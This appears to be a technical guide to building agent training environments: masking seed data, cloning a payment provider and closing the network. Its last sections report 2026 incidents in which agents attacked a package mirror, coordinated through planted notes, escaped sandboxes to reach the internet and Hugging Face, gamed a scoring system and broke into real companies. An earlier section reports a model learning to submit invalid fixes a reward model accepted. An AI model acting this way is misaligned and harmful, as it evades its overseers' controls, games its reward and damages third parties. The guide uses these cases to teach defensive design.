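Masking replaces the values that identify people. The replacement has to be consistent, so that one customer's email address becomes the same invented address in the orders table, the queue and the provider's records. Otherwise the agent can't match a payment to a refund. A common method computes each replacement from the original value and a secret key. If the method used no key, anyone with a list of email addresses could compute the replacements and compare them with the masked data.

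Masking can also remove the evidence a task depends on. For example, shifting each customer's dates by a different random amount hides when they shopped, but it also hides that many refunds timed out on the same afternoon, the clue that points to the provider. Shifting all dates by the same amount keeps the clue but protects customers much less.

The sale of Spirit Airlines' records illustrates this conflict. Google agreed to pay the bankrupt airline $10 million for an archive with about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google would choose and pay the firm that removed the identities, and that the firm had to preserve referential integrity. This means the links between particular emails, IT tickets and code revisions stay intact after the names are gone, as HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines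 To Train AI* explains. An agent needs those links to learn how a piece of work unfolded, but they can also help someone identify who did it.

Free text is harder to mask than columns. A program that replaces every name in the customer table will not remove a customer's knee operation from a support note about returned shoes. In Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026), a lawyer at EPIC, a privacy organisation that opposed the Spirit sale in court, warned that emails and messages contain unstructured details such as medical appointments and family problems. Pattern searches find most card numbers and email addresses but few details of this kind. Logs are also hard to mask, and may contain passwords or access keys. It is safer to delete any text that no workflow reads and replace the rest with newly written text.

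### Why masked customers may still be identifiable

A pattern of purchases can identify a customer even if every name is invented. Suppose the shop sells one item per order, takes 1,000 orders a day and has 5,000 equally popular products. If someone knows that a colleague ordered a certain tent on a certain day, an average of 0.2 other orders will match, so about 82% of the time the colleague's order is the only one. That order reveals the colleague's invented name, which is linked to everything else they have bought. Buyers of very popular products are harder to find, but knowing a second purchase is usually enough to identify them.

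Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data is pseudonymised if linking it to a person requires additional information, such as a secret key. It remains personal data for a company that holds that information, so the company's legal duties still apply. The shop holds the original database, so its masked copy is pseudonymised at best and is still personal data.

Removing names also isn't enough, because a record may still be too confidential to share even if no one can trace it to a person. *Spirit Flight Attendants Fight Google's Data Bid for AI* (Hindustan Times) reports that the flight attendants' union raised this objection in the Spirit case. The union withdrew its objection after Google agreed to leave out several categories of data, including medical data, drug-test results and disciplinary records. Google also accepted a review by an independent assessor and promised not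 to re-identify anyone. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the court approved the sale on these terms in November. A team that masks its own data can copy the first two measures by omitting sensitive categories and asking someone outside the team to try to identify people.

### When a model learns the records

A model may later reproduce records it was trained on. Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack* cites a 2020 study by teams from OpenAI and Google, which showed that large language models can memorise passages word for word and the right prompts can extract them. Deleting the environment afterwards does not remove what the model has memorised.

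Reinforcement learning probably carries less of this risk than training directly on the documents. Group-relative training changes the likelihood of tokens the model wrote, and most customer records appear in text it only read. But an agent that corrects an order may write the customer's name or address in its commands, and training reinforces those tokens if the episode succeeds. This can happen repeatedly because the same customers can appear in many episodes. The risk is higher if the team also trains the model to imitate recorded episodes or predict what the environment returns.

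A team can test whether a model has memorised records from the environment by planting a few unique invented strings among them, such as a customer with a random 12-character reference number. If the trained model can complete the number outside the environment, it may have memorised real records as well. A model that can't complete the number could still have memorised something else.

### How Echoverse combined public and generated data

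Pandya and colleagues used both public and generated data for Echoverse. The lodging marketplace uses Inside Airbnb, a public dataset compiled from visible rental listings, and the forum uses an existing collection of public comments. They found no rich public dataset for mail, calendar, banking or health records, so they used a program to generate records, which had to be numerous and consistent with each other. The table also shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in each environment.

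| Environment | Source | Tables | Rows | Main records | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodging marketplace | Public | 23 | 180,000 | 3,700 listings, 5,400 bookings, 5,300 reviews | 50.4% |
| Forum | Public | 11 | 4.0 million | 127,000 posts, 2.55 million comments, 662,000 users | 88.7% |
| Mail | Generated | 13 | 5,200 | 1,100 emails, 374 contacts | 74.5% |
| Calendar | Generated | 13 | 2,200 | 196 events, 374 contacts | 78.1% |
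| Bank | Generated | 10 | 1,800 | 100 accounts, 201 transfers, 672 bills | 92.8% |
| Health records | Generated | 14 | 2,800 | 250 prior authorisations, 250 denials, 1,300 documents | 78.4% |

The bank's row count can't be right as it stands, because Pandya and colleagues also list 4,100 transactions in it.

Public data provides more rows. The lodging marketplace, which uses it, has about 35 times as many as the largest of the four generated databases. But more rows don't necessarily make the tasks harder. GPT-5.4 did better in the forum, which has four million rows, than in the health records, which have 2,800. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but row count is a poor way to judge seed data.

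Public data usually lacks records of what people do in private. Pandya and colleagues describe the marketplace's listings, hosts, reviews and amenities as real, but not its bookings, which they presumably had to generate. For the shop, a public product catalogue could supply thousands of realistic items but no refunds. Public data can also describe real people, as forum comments do, so it still needs a privacy check. A model may have seen the dataset in earlier training and answer from memory instead of searching. The team can prevent this by changing some of the values.

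Echoverse fixes the seed data and the calendar date, so a task means the same thing in every episode. Correct answers come from queries on the seed data. If the team changes the data, it rebuilds and checks the reference database before republishing it.

### Generating records by running the application

Rows written straight into the tables tend to be too clean, because the program that writes them knows only the current format. For the shop, it would be better to create the history by running the application:

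1. Start the oldest version of the shop that still matters, with an empty database and a fixed starting value for random numbers.
2. Let simulated customers place orders and return items, in the proportions counted in the production backup.
3. Have the stand-in for the payment provider refuse some refunds and answer others too late, which creates ordinary retries and double refunds.
4. Upgrade the application version by version, changing the database as the real shop did.
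5. Save the list of double refunds outside the environment, where only the grader can read it.

The database and the provider's records then agree wherever they should, and the team has an answer key, which a production copy lacks. This method takes more work than writing rows directly, and the history still contains only the faults that the team or the old code produces.

### Fictional companies

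Some vendors invent an entire company. *The Atlantic* described several such projects, according to a summary by the radio station WOWO. Turing, a technology company, created a fictional pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, whose employees have salaries and personal lives. Another project simulates a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. Dates and names must match across such documents, or the agent will investigate unintended contradictions.

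Invented companies reflect their creators' assumptions. Employees at the fictional Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, and the *Atlantic* report raises the question of whether agents could adopt such norms. No evidence shows that they do, but an agent that learns to assign work there would be practising in a badly run office.

Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, told *Wired* that tasks simulated by experts missed the disorder of a real company, Infobae reports. This is plausible, as the shop's old refund formats are the sort of detail an expert would leave out. But Foody sells real company data, and he offered no experiment comparing agents trained on real and simulated data.

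### The trade in company code and records

According to ChinaTalk, vendors now spend heavily on companies' private code repositories and turn the past bugs and fixes into tasks. The public repository collections work the same way, but a model is less likely to have seen private code. A repository alone still produces only small container tasks. Spirit Airlines' archive is potentially more useful for full-stack environments because it includes 516 repositories along with the messages and documents around them (IBTimes UK, *Flight Attendants' Union Objects to Google's Purchase of Spirit Airlines' Employee Data*).

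Micro1, another vendor, offers something close to ready-made seed data. According to Inc. Russia, it freezes a company's records at a certain date and supplies them as a simulation. Micro1 says it pays between $100,000 and $2 million for one medium-sized company's data. In *Don’t Delete Your Old Slack*, Small (2026) reports that Micro1's chief executive admits its removal of identities is not foolproof.

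Smaller archives come from failed start-ups. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps companies shut down, has arranged nearly 100 sales for $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Jacobs in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*. Agents trained mostly on such records would learn from companies that failed, which may or may not matter for routine tasks.

A buyer also needs proof that the seller owns the data. IBTimes UK reports that Nick Heiner, who works on training environments at Surge AI, was offered a large company's code for millions of dollars and concluded that the sellers had no right to it. Even a lawful sale may surprise the employees who wrote the messages, since they often have no say in it and receive no payment.

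### A checklist for seed data

- **Cases:** Do the records contain every fault on the team's list, along with similar records that the agent should leave alone?
- **Shortcuts:** Does a simple but wrong rule, such as counting payments, still solve the task? If so, add records that break it.
- **Links:** Do the database, the queue and the provider's records agree everywhere except at the planted faults?
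- **History:** Do some records use older formats that the application still has to read?
- **Proportions:** Are rare cases about as rare as in production? If the team has added more of them for training, has it kept a realistic version for testing?
- **Answers:** Does the team know which records are affected, and is that list out of the agent's reach?
- **People:** Has someone outside the team tried to identify a customer, and searched the free text and logs for personal details and secrets?
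- **Rights:** Does the team have permission to train on the data, and can it find and delete every copy?
- **Versions:** Do the seed data, the tasks and the correct answers carry the same version number?

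## Standing in for outside services

Seed data sets the payment provider's records at the start of the episode. Once the agent starts working, the shop's worker sends new refund requests, and a stand-in for the provider has to answer them and add to those records. The email service needs a stand-in too, and other applications depend on maps, identity checks or delivery companies that a training team doesn't run.

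### Six ways to answer a request

The team can use the live service or one of five replacements. The first is a test mode, a separate version of the service that the provider runs for its customers' developers. A payment service's test mode usually accepts invented card numbers and moves no money. With recorded traffic, the team saves real requests and answers, then replays a saved answer when a matching request arrives. Mocks return prepared answers, and functional clones work out each answer from their own records. The fifth replacement is a language model that writes the answers.

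| Stand-in | Unexpected request | State | Drift from the original | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Gets the real answer | Yes, but the team can't reset it | None, though the service may change during training | Fees, blocked requests and real consequences |
| Test mode | Usually gets the real answer | Yes, on the provider's machines | Small, since the provider updates it | Little to build, but the provider limits its use |
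| Recorded traffic | Gets no answer, or the closest recorded one | No | Grows from the day of recording | Cheap to record, with extra work on matching requests |
| Mock | Gets an error or a default answer | Usually none | Grows whenever the provider changes something | The least work |
| Functional clone | Gets an answer if the team built that feature | Yes, and it resets with the environment | Grows with every change the team misses | The most work to build and maintain |
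| Model prediction | Always gets a plausible answer, right or wrong | Only what the system puts in the model's input | Grows as the model's training data ages | Computing power for every request |

Unexpected requests matter more in training than in ordinary software testing. A test sends only the requests its author chose, while an agent may send others, such as cancelling a refund or searching payments by date. If the stand-in doesn't support a request, a clear error is the safest response because the team can find it in the logs. If it returns a plausible wrong answer instead, the agent will act on it, and people might not notice.

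A test mode is the quickest way to start, and it may be enough for a developer checking one fix. It suits training less well because its records sit outside the environment, where a microVM snapshot can't capture them. A run of 10,240 episodes would need 10,240 fresh test accounts, each loaded with the same payment history. The refund task also depends on late responses, and few test modes let a team choose which request gets one.

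### The case against training on live services

Pandya and colleagues list five requirements for a reinforcement-learning environment and argue that the live web meets none of them. They compare the live web with applications whose database the team owns. They don't discuss a payment provider's test mode, but the test-mode column below applies the same requirements to it.

| Requirement | Live web | Test mode | Application the team owns |
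|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reset | Listings, dates and layouts move, so no two episodes of a task start alike | A new account is empty until the team reloads its history | The system restores a snapshot |
| Many episodes | Sites slow down or block automated visitors | The provider limits requests | Copies run in parallel |
| Trustworthy reward | A second model has to judge from screenshots | The grader can look up the payments | The grader reads the database |
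| Stability during a run | Redesigns and new listings change what a task means | The provider may update it at any time | Code and seed data stay fixed |
| Safe destructive actions | Changes to real accounts are permanent | No money moves | The team discards a damaged copy |

Pandya and colleagues warn that a model assigning reward from screenshots typically errs by accepting an agent's confident report of an action that never took effect. Such errors add some noise to a benchmark average, but in training they teach the agent to make confident reports.

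The table's five points rest on reasoning, not a live-web training run, and they don't apply equally to every task. For the shop, safety alone is enough reason to use a stand-in, because the live site takes real money. The next section covers the harm that agents did to real services in 2026. A task that only reads public pages can't do that kind of damage and leaves little to reset.

### WebGym: training on live websites anyway

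In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on real websites. They argue that artificial or small collections of tasks can't prepare an agent for real sites, because those sites vary so much and change so often. For example, an online shop may show different products on every visit, so the same clicks can lead to different results.

The web tasks come from ten existing collections, and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each task that lists the facts a successful attempt must establish. The number of facts measures the task's difficulty, and tasks with enough facts can be split into easier ones. For example, a task that asks for an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner has nine facts in three groups: whether the concert qualifies, who the pianist is, and where and when it takes place. Different combinations of these groups produce five easier tasks. The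 final training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. About 80% of the tasks are easy, with at most three facts, and 20 websites account for about half of all tasks.

The grader, GPT-4o, can't access a website's database, so it selects the screenshots that contain evidence and checks each fact in the rubric against them and the agent's answer. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if every fact holds. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on 80 episodes. The rubric made GPT-4o's positive verdicts more reliable, but also made it reject more attempts that people considered correct.

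Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, from 26.2% to 42.9%. The test had 1,167 tasks, each on a different website that never appeared in training. GPT-4o scored 27.1%, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks. The same kind of judge supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly.

The training method avoids some of the problems that Pandya and colleagues describe. It learns only from successful episodes, so if a website times out, the episode is wasted, but training doesn't make the agent's actions in it less likely. The method also doesn't compare episodes within a group, so they don't need identical starting states. Group-relative training, which the earlier sections assume, has neither advantage.

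The volume was also manageable. The system collected 1,800 episodes in about half an hour, four to five times as fast as a system that makes every browser wait for the slowest. If it drew tasks evenly, the 20 most common websites would receive an average of 45 episodes each in that time. The system also keeps a list of websites that refuse access and avoids them.

In *Weblica*, an Apple study, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) argue that timeouts and the blocking of automated visitors make WebGym's training unstable and hard to reproduce. They don't compare the same model trained with and without live sites, so the size of the problem is unknown. WebGym does show that training on live sites can teach an agent to find information on unfamiliar public pages. That result doesn't apply to the shop, which depends on a particular provider and can't switch to another website when requests fail.

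### Recording and replaying traffic

Kar and colleagues recorded real websites so that training would no longer need them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An agent attempts a task on the real website while the system saves every request and answer.
2. The system replays the session and notes which requests find no saved answer. The usual cause is a value that changes on every visit, such as a timestamp or session token.
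3. Software compares the failed requests with the recording and writes rules for that website, which tell the system to ignore those values. It also supplies invented answers for requests that don't affect the task, such as visitor statistics.
4. The system replays the session with the network closed and keeps it only if the agent still completes the task.

This produced 15,600 recorded environments, each with a task. Kar and colleagues also had a coding agent write new websites, which run entirely in the browser and save values there, such as the contents of a cart. They used 2,560 of these websites for training. The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B before training with versions trained on each kind of site. All three benchmarks use live websites.

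| Benchmark | Before training | Recorded sites | Generated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |

The DeepShop difference between the two kinds of site is small enough that it could be noise, and part of each gain comes from an earlier stage in which the model imitated 51,700 successful episodes. Even so, the generated sites did at least as well as recordings of real ones, probably because the agent could change things in them, while a recording contains only what happened during one visit. Actions on the generated sites also took 50 to 150 milliseconds instead of about 1.5 seconds, which helped shorten training by 30 to 40%.

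Replay fails for the shop's payment provider. The unique key on each refund request looks exactly like the changing values that the rules are supposed to ignore. If the rules ignore it, every refund of the same amount on the same order looks like a repeat, and the replay returns the old confirmation whether or not the agent has fixed the bug. But a new refund gets no answer if the rules match on the key, because its key isn't in the recording. No rule can solve this, because the right answer depends on which payments the provider has already made.

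Recordings work much better for services that only supply information. If the shop looks up exchange rates or postal addresses, the team can record the answers for every currency and address in the seed data. The stand-in should return an error for any other lookup rather than the closest recorded match, which may be another customer's address.

### Functional clones at real addresses

A functional clone avoids the replay problem because it updates its own records. REAL (Garg et al., 2025) is a benchmark of deterministic replicas of 11 websites, in which the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same pages. A team can host the replicas itself, so an agent can place and cancel orders without affecting anyone. However, REAL covers far fewer sites than WebGym, which has 127,645.

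Google's Mirror Dimension, which became public in November 2026, has thousands of simulated sites, including shops, social networks and recipe collections. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) explains how Chrome's security team uses it to test the agent behind auto browse, a mode in which Chrome visits websites and fills in forms for the user. The agent opens real addresses, but none of its requests reach the internet:

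1. The agent enters an address such as www.youtube.com in a Chrome browser that runs inside a gVisor sandbox.
2. The sandbox intercepts the connection and sends it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the website.
3. The proxy creates a certificate for that address. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a site is genuine, and would normally block one from an unknown issuer. Google has installed its own issuer as trusted in the sandboxed browser.
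4. The proxy returns a page from the simulated site.

Google could do this because it controlled both the network and the simulation, according to Infobae's *Qué es la "dimensión espejo" de Google* (2026). To do the same to an ordinary user, an attacker on the network would need administrator rights on the user's computer.

Real addresses also reduce evaluation awareness, since a single test domain for every site would reveal the simulation. The Chrome team had a similar problem with its simulated attacks, which hide instructions in a page to mislead the agent. The team first selected each attack with an extra setting in the page's address, and models often noticed. It now sends the setting in a part of the request that doesn't appear in the address.

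A person defines the scenarios, and AI agents build the sites. A research agent writes a specification, which for a shop might include a cart that keeps its contents, promotional codes and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code, and critic agents check whether forms reject invalid input, whether the code produces errors and how the pages look on different screens. These checks can establish that a site works, but they don't compare its rules with those of the original. That is acceptable for a recipe site, but an agent trained on a simulated payment provider with plausible but incorrect refund rules would learn to write incorrect code.

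Mirror Dimension is mainly meant to test safeguards. An engineer can write a few dozen attacks a day by hand, while the automated system produces more than 1,000 per engineer. Infobae describes it as a training environment too, and reports that the Chrome team wants other Google researchers to use it. Mirror Dimension is good evidence that a company can build simulated sites in large numbers, but tests of safeguards can't show whether an agent trained on those sites would do better on the real web.

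The shop can use the same method for a single service. Its code contains the payment provider's real address, which the team can direct to the clone inside the microVM, installing a private certificate issuer there as well. Replacing the real address with a test address would put an artificial change in the repository the agent is editing. Some programming libraries keep their own list of trusted issuers, so the team may have to add the private issuer in several places. The team should create the issuer for this environment alone and never trust it on other machines.

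### Letting a model predict the answers

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces program execution in repository tasks with predictions by language models. Commands that read or edit files still run. When the agent runs a program, a transition model predicts the printed output, error messages and exit code. When the agent submits its fix, a reward model predicts the results of the hidden tests and sets the reward. Nobody has to install the project, so Sun and colleagues could collect 16,600 new tasks from 3,763 repositories without discarding those that fail to build. However, training needs servers to run the two prediction models.

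Both models were trained on recordings of agents in real containers. Each request to them also includes the human fix, which the agent never sees, to help them predict what the agent's version will do.

The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 52.0% after imitating episodes from the simulated environment, and 55.0% after reinforcement learning there. The benchmark ran in real containers. In a matched comparison, the model scored 52.2% after training on 5,700 simulated episodes and 51.4% after training on 5,700 episodes from containers, a difference of four tasks out of 500. Simulated output therefore seems good enough for collecting examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning added about 15 tasks, but there is no matched comparison with reinforcement learning in containers.

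Prediction errors did more harm when an agent had to rely on the predicted output to solve benchmark tasks. An agent using MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of tasks with real output, 60.2% with output from a 72-billion-parameter transition model, and 55.2% with output from a smaller one. The agent can look for a bug that doesn't exist after a false error message, or miss a real one after a false success. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent can often recover from small errors by running another check.

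An agent can't recover from a wrong reward in this way. The best reward model agreed with the real tests on 77% of episodes. Of the episodes it passed, 22% had failed the real tests, and it rejected 19% of the episodes that had succeeded. Having the human fix as a guide might also bias it against correct solutions that look different, though Sun and colleagues don't report testing this. In one training run, they used a reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, episodes became much shorter because the agent had learned to submit brief, invalid fixes that the model accepted, which is a form of reward hacking.

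A payment provider would be harder to predict than a test run. SWE-World always has the real files and a correct fix to work from, whereas a provider's answer depends on every earlier payment. A model without those records might confirm a refund and then leave it out of the payment list. The team could store the payments in a database and include them in each request, but that would mean building a large part of a clone. Prediction makes more sense for text that has no single correct form, such as a customer's reply to an email.

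### What an always-successful mock can't teach

A mock that confirms every refund at once never produces a timeout. When a real refund request times out, the worker can't tell whether the request was lost, the provider paid but its confirmation was lost, or the payment is still in progress. Suppose 1,000 requests time out and the provider has paid 300 of them. If the worker retries each one with a new idempotency key, 300 customers are refunded twice. If it never retries, 700 customers receive nothing. If it retries with the original key, every customer is refunded once. With the mock, all three versions of the worker earn the same reward, so training can't favour the correct one.

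Adding a timeout to the mock helps only if the test covers more than one case. In the small version of the task, the mock times out only after paying, so an agent can pass by removing the retry. The test needs a second case in which the request times out without a payment, so that a worker that never retries will fail.

A mock service needs to store the idempotency key from each request so that it can detect duplicates. Otherwise, it responds the same way to a correct retry, which reuses the original key, and a harmful one, which sends a new key and can repeat the action.

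Many providers also send the shop a separate notification when a refund has gone through, perhaps minutes after the request. It may arrive twice, or out of sequence with other notifications about the same order. A mock that only answers requests never sends these notifications, so the code that handles them never runs, and the agent could break it without losing any reward.

### Behaviours the clone must reproduce

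The table lists the provider behaviours that the refund workflow can encounter. Details vary by provider, so the team should check each row against its own provider's documentation.

| Behaviour | What the clone does | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated key | Returns the first result without paying again | The worker creates a new key for each retry |
| Same key, different amount | Rejects the request | The worker uses one key for two returned items |
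| Lost confirmation | Pays, then lets the request time out | The worker treats a timeout as a failure |
| Lost request | Lets the request time out without paying | The worker treats a timeout as a success |
| Slow refund | Reports it as pending, then as paid or failed | The shop marks the refund as paid too early |
| Notifications | Sends some late, twice or in the wrong order | The shop records the same payment twice |
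| Refund limit | Refuses to refund more than the customer paid | The agent enters a wrong amount |
| Payment search | Returns long lists one page at a time | The agent reads only the first page and misses orders |
| Request limit | Rejects requests that arrive too quickly | The agent's correction script has no pauses |

The refund limit also constrains the seed data, because the two payments in a double refund can't total more than the customer originally paid. If a customer paid $100 and returned a $30 item, the provider may refund the $30 twice. If the customer returned the whole order, a provider with this limit would refuse the second $100 refund. Generating the history through the clone enforces the limit automatically, but rows written directly into the tables may include double refunds that the provider would have refused.

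The clone must also produce the same faults in every episode of a group. It should choose faults based on the refund's identifier, not a random draw for each request, because agents may process refunds in different orders, and even with a fixed seed the same fault could then hit different refunds. With the identifier, refund 4182 loses its first confirmation in all eight episodes, whenever the agent processes it. Delays should follow the environment's clock, so that pausing an episode doesn't make a notification late.

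The email service needs none of this and can remain a mock. If the team later adds a workflow in which messages bounce and staff have to reach the customer another way, the mock will need to keep a list of addresses that fail.

### Comparing the clone with the real provider

The provider's test mode is a poor training environment but a good reference for checking the clone:

1. Write short sequences of requests that cover the table, such as a refund, a retry with the same key and a search for the resulting payments.
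2. Create the same starting payments in the test mode and the clone, and run every sequence on both.
3. Compare the status codes, the fields in each answer, the error messages and the final list of payments. Ignore identifiers and times, which will always differ.
4. To test lost confirmations, place a small program between the worker and each service that discards an answer after the payment has gone through. Both services should then handle the retry in the same way.
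5. Repeat the comparison on a schedule, and whenever the provider releases a new version.

A test mode may also differ from the live service, especially in its timing. The team can use the shop's production logs to measure how often requests time out and how long notifications take, and the clone should use similar figures. If training needs more timeouts, the team can raise the rate. If the test mode doesn't match the documentation, a person can make and refund a few small purchases through the live service, using the team's own card.

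The comparison covers only requests that the team thought to include, and agents will send others. The clone should log every request it doesn't support. Some will be the agent's mistakes, which the real provider would have rejected too. If the real provider would have accepted a request, the team should exclude that episode from training, add the missing behaviour to the clone and include the request in the next comparison.

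## Closing the network and keeping real credentials out

The shop's clone of the payment provider answers at the provider's real address. If the network rules fail, a refund request can go to the real company instead, and if the environment holds a working key, real money moves. A small container rarely carries this risk, because its image already contains everything the tests need and the team can switch the network off. A running application normally depends on other machines in four ways:

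- It installs packages, usually from a public registry.
- It looks up names. A lookup service turns a name such as the provider's web address into a numeric address, and usually passes unfamiliar names on to the internet.
- It calls outside services to send mail, move money or fetch information.
- It holds credentials for those services, and a real credential often works from any machine.

Each of these can lead to a real system. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems several times, twice during training.

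| Date | Agents | Setting | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January | Anthropic's | Evaluation | A test company's environments had internet access that should have been off |
| May | OpenAI's | Training | Agents could write to a shared package service, and a flaw in it led to the internet |
| June and July | OpenAI's | Evaluation | The package service had further flaws |
| Disclosed in August | OpenAI's | Evaluation | The same test company had again left internet access on by mistake |
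| Disclosed in August | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Evaluation | A government institute allowed internet access without clear rules for its use |
| 20 September | OpenAI's | Training | A filter missed some name lookups, and the automatic stop did not work |

### From OpenAI's training runs to Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents installed packages from an internal mirror, a company-run service that stands in for the public registries, and some could also read web pages through a central cache. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the trouble began during training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach from the closed network. It attacked the mirror to find a way out but failed. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file and left a note in the mirror asking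 other agents to upload it. Many agents shared a credential that let them write to the mirror as well as read from it, so the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror.

OpenAI's evaluations relied on the same kind of mirror. From 26 June, agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, took administrator control of one. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The mirror stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential and resumed the evaluation on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging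 Face disclosed the attack.

OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to examine the July events. They were Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could pass tasks that had no solution.

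The model behind most of the attack had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and that some of this probing earned reward. A leak in a training environment can therefore damage whatever the agent reaches and also teach the agent that looking for leaks earns reward. The evidence for the second effect comes from OpenAI's own review, since Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training runs. The review also can't separate the effect of the leak from that of other faults in the same run.

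### Evaluations with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All three cases began in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. The models did not have to break out of these environments, because they had internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about this access, and the prompt wrongly told the models that there was none.

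In the most serious of the three cases, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model took credentials and customer-type records from the real company's database. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public package registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, the model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a similar case at Irregular, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website because a fictional target shared its name.

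Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In a later, harsher assessment, it concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. The assessment also added a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as serious. This is some evidence that its training environments did not leak in the same way. But Anthropic's own model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had selected, and METR has not yet published its independent investigation.

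### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI had to find information about the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on what followed. After the search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried to contact search engines and a chatbot directly, but the network blocked it. It then got questions to a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of name lookups.

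The agent did little harm, but OpenAI's safety case had assumed that it could not reach the live internet. The reward already penalised this behaviour, which shows that a penalty can't replace a barrier. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic stop then failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

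OpenAI abandoned the run and in September paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. This was its second pause. It had stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with each other, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

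OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses its agents found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, and said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. The case for resuming therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's own tests. By 22 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Blocking egress by default

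The safest starting rule is to block all egress, the network traffic that leaves the environment. The team then opens each connection the workflow needs. A list of forbidden addresses is much weaker because it blocks only the destinations someone thought of.

The network rule has to operate outside the machine that runs the agent's code, because an agent with administrator rights inside a microVM can change any firewall there. In July, one of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's separate outbound controls blocked it, but it got out through the package mirror. Even a strong microVM is little help if the agent can use a service that has its own internet access.

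Both companies have tightened these rules. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and enforces network limits at the sandbox and across the cluster. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Closing the network makes the environment less realistic because the agent loses web search, online documentation and other developers' advice. A stored copy of the documentation replaces part of this and stays the same in every episode, but it gives the agent no practice in judging outdated or contradictory advice, which is a regular part of software work.

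### Packages and name lookups

OpenAI's package mirror was meant to reduce contact with the outside world, but it became the main way for agents to reach it. The mirror was dangerous because agents could write to it and it could make internet requests on their behalf. Many mirrors make such requests, fetching a package from the public registry when someone first asks for it.

A training environment needs something simpler, such as a fixed set of packages that the team downloads once and attaches to each microVM as a read-only disk. The agent then has no shared service to attack and nowhere to leave a note for other episodes. If the collection is too large for that, the team can run a mirror that holds a fixed set of files, accepts no uploads and has no internet connection. The earlier advice that episodes may share a package library applies only under these conditions.

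With a fixed set of packages, the agent can't pick a library that the team left out or install a newly released security update. For the shop, the team should include several versions of each library and a few plausible alternatives, so that the agent still has to choose. A request for a missing package should return a clear error, and the team should review the log of failed requests before the next run.

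Name lookup needs equally strict limits. The environment should run its own lookup service that lists only the shop's programs, the payment provider and the email service. The service should report that any other name doesn't exist, and it should have no connection to any other lookup service. After the September incident, OpenAI restricted lookups and added blocking controls at two independent layers.

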